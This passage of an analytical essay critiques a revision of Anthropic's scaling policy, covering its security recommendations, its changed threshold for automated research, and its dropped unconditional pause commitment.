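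The change matters more for stronger models. Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model that could automate AI research have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should stop standard operations by leading state hacking organisations. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and externally reviewed Risk Reports. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to reach SL4 before going further, so it could fall short of the security it publicly recommends and keep training without breaking its plan.

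The threshold also became harder to reach. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automated research. In April, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, Anthropic also required progress to reach twice the fastest rate it had observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

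Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones press on, had not yet arisen. It thought this likely enough to prepare for, but it could have prepared without giving up its commitment to pause. The 2023 policy already had an emergency exception, and the October 2024 version included a provision for a dangerous rival. Anthropic leaves out that second provision when it describes its previous commitment as made regardless of what other developers would do. With a pause as the default, the company would have had to identify the rival and defend its exception. METR's 2023 escape clause was stricter still, since it required a developer to exhaust its other options and tell the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

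The new arrangement may also put less pressure on the company to finish its safeguards. Anthropic counts the policy's effect as a "forcing function" among its past successes and hopes that the roadmap will have the same effect. But staff have a much stronger reason to finish the security work if they know that the next model cannot begin training without it than if the penalty for missing the goal is a poor grade from the company itself.

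Anthropic's argument is most convincing for long pauses. Security against the most capable states could take years to build, and a company that had promised to stop for that long while its rivals continued might well abandon the promise when it mattered most. Admitting this in advance is more honest. The argument is weaker for short pauses, because the company would fall much less far behind. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to six months whatever its rivals did, and made only longer pauses depend on what they did.
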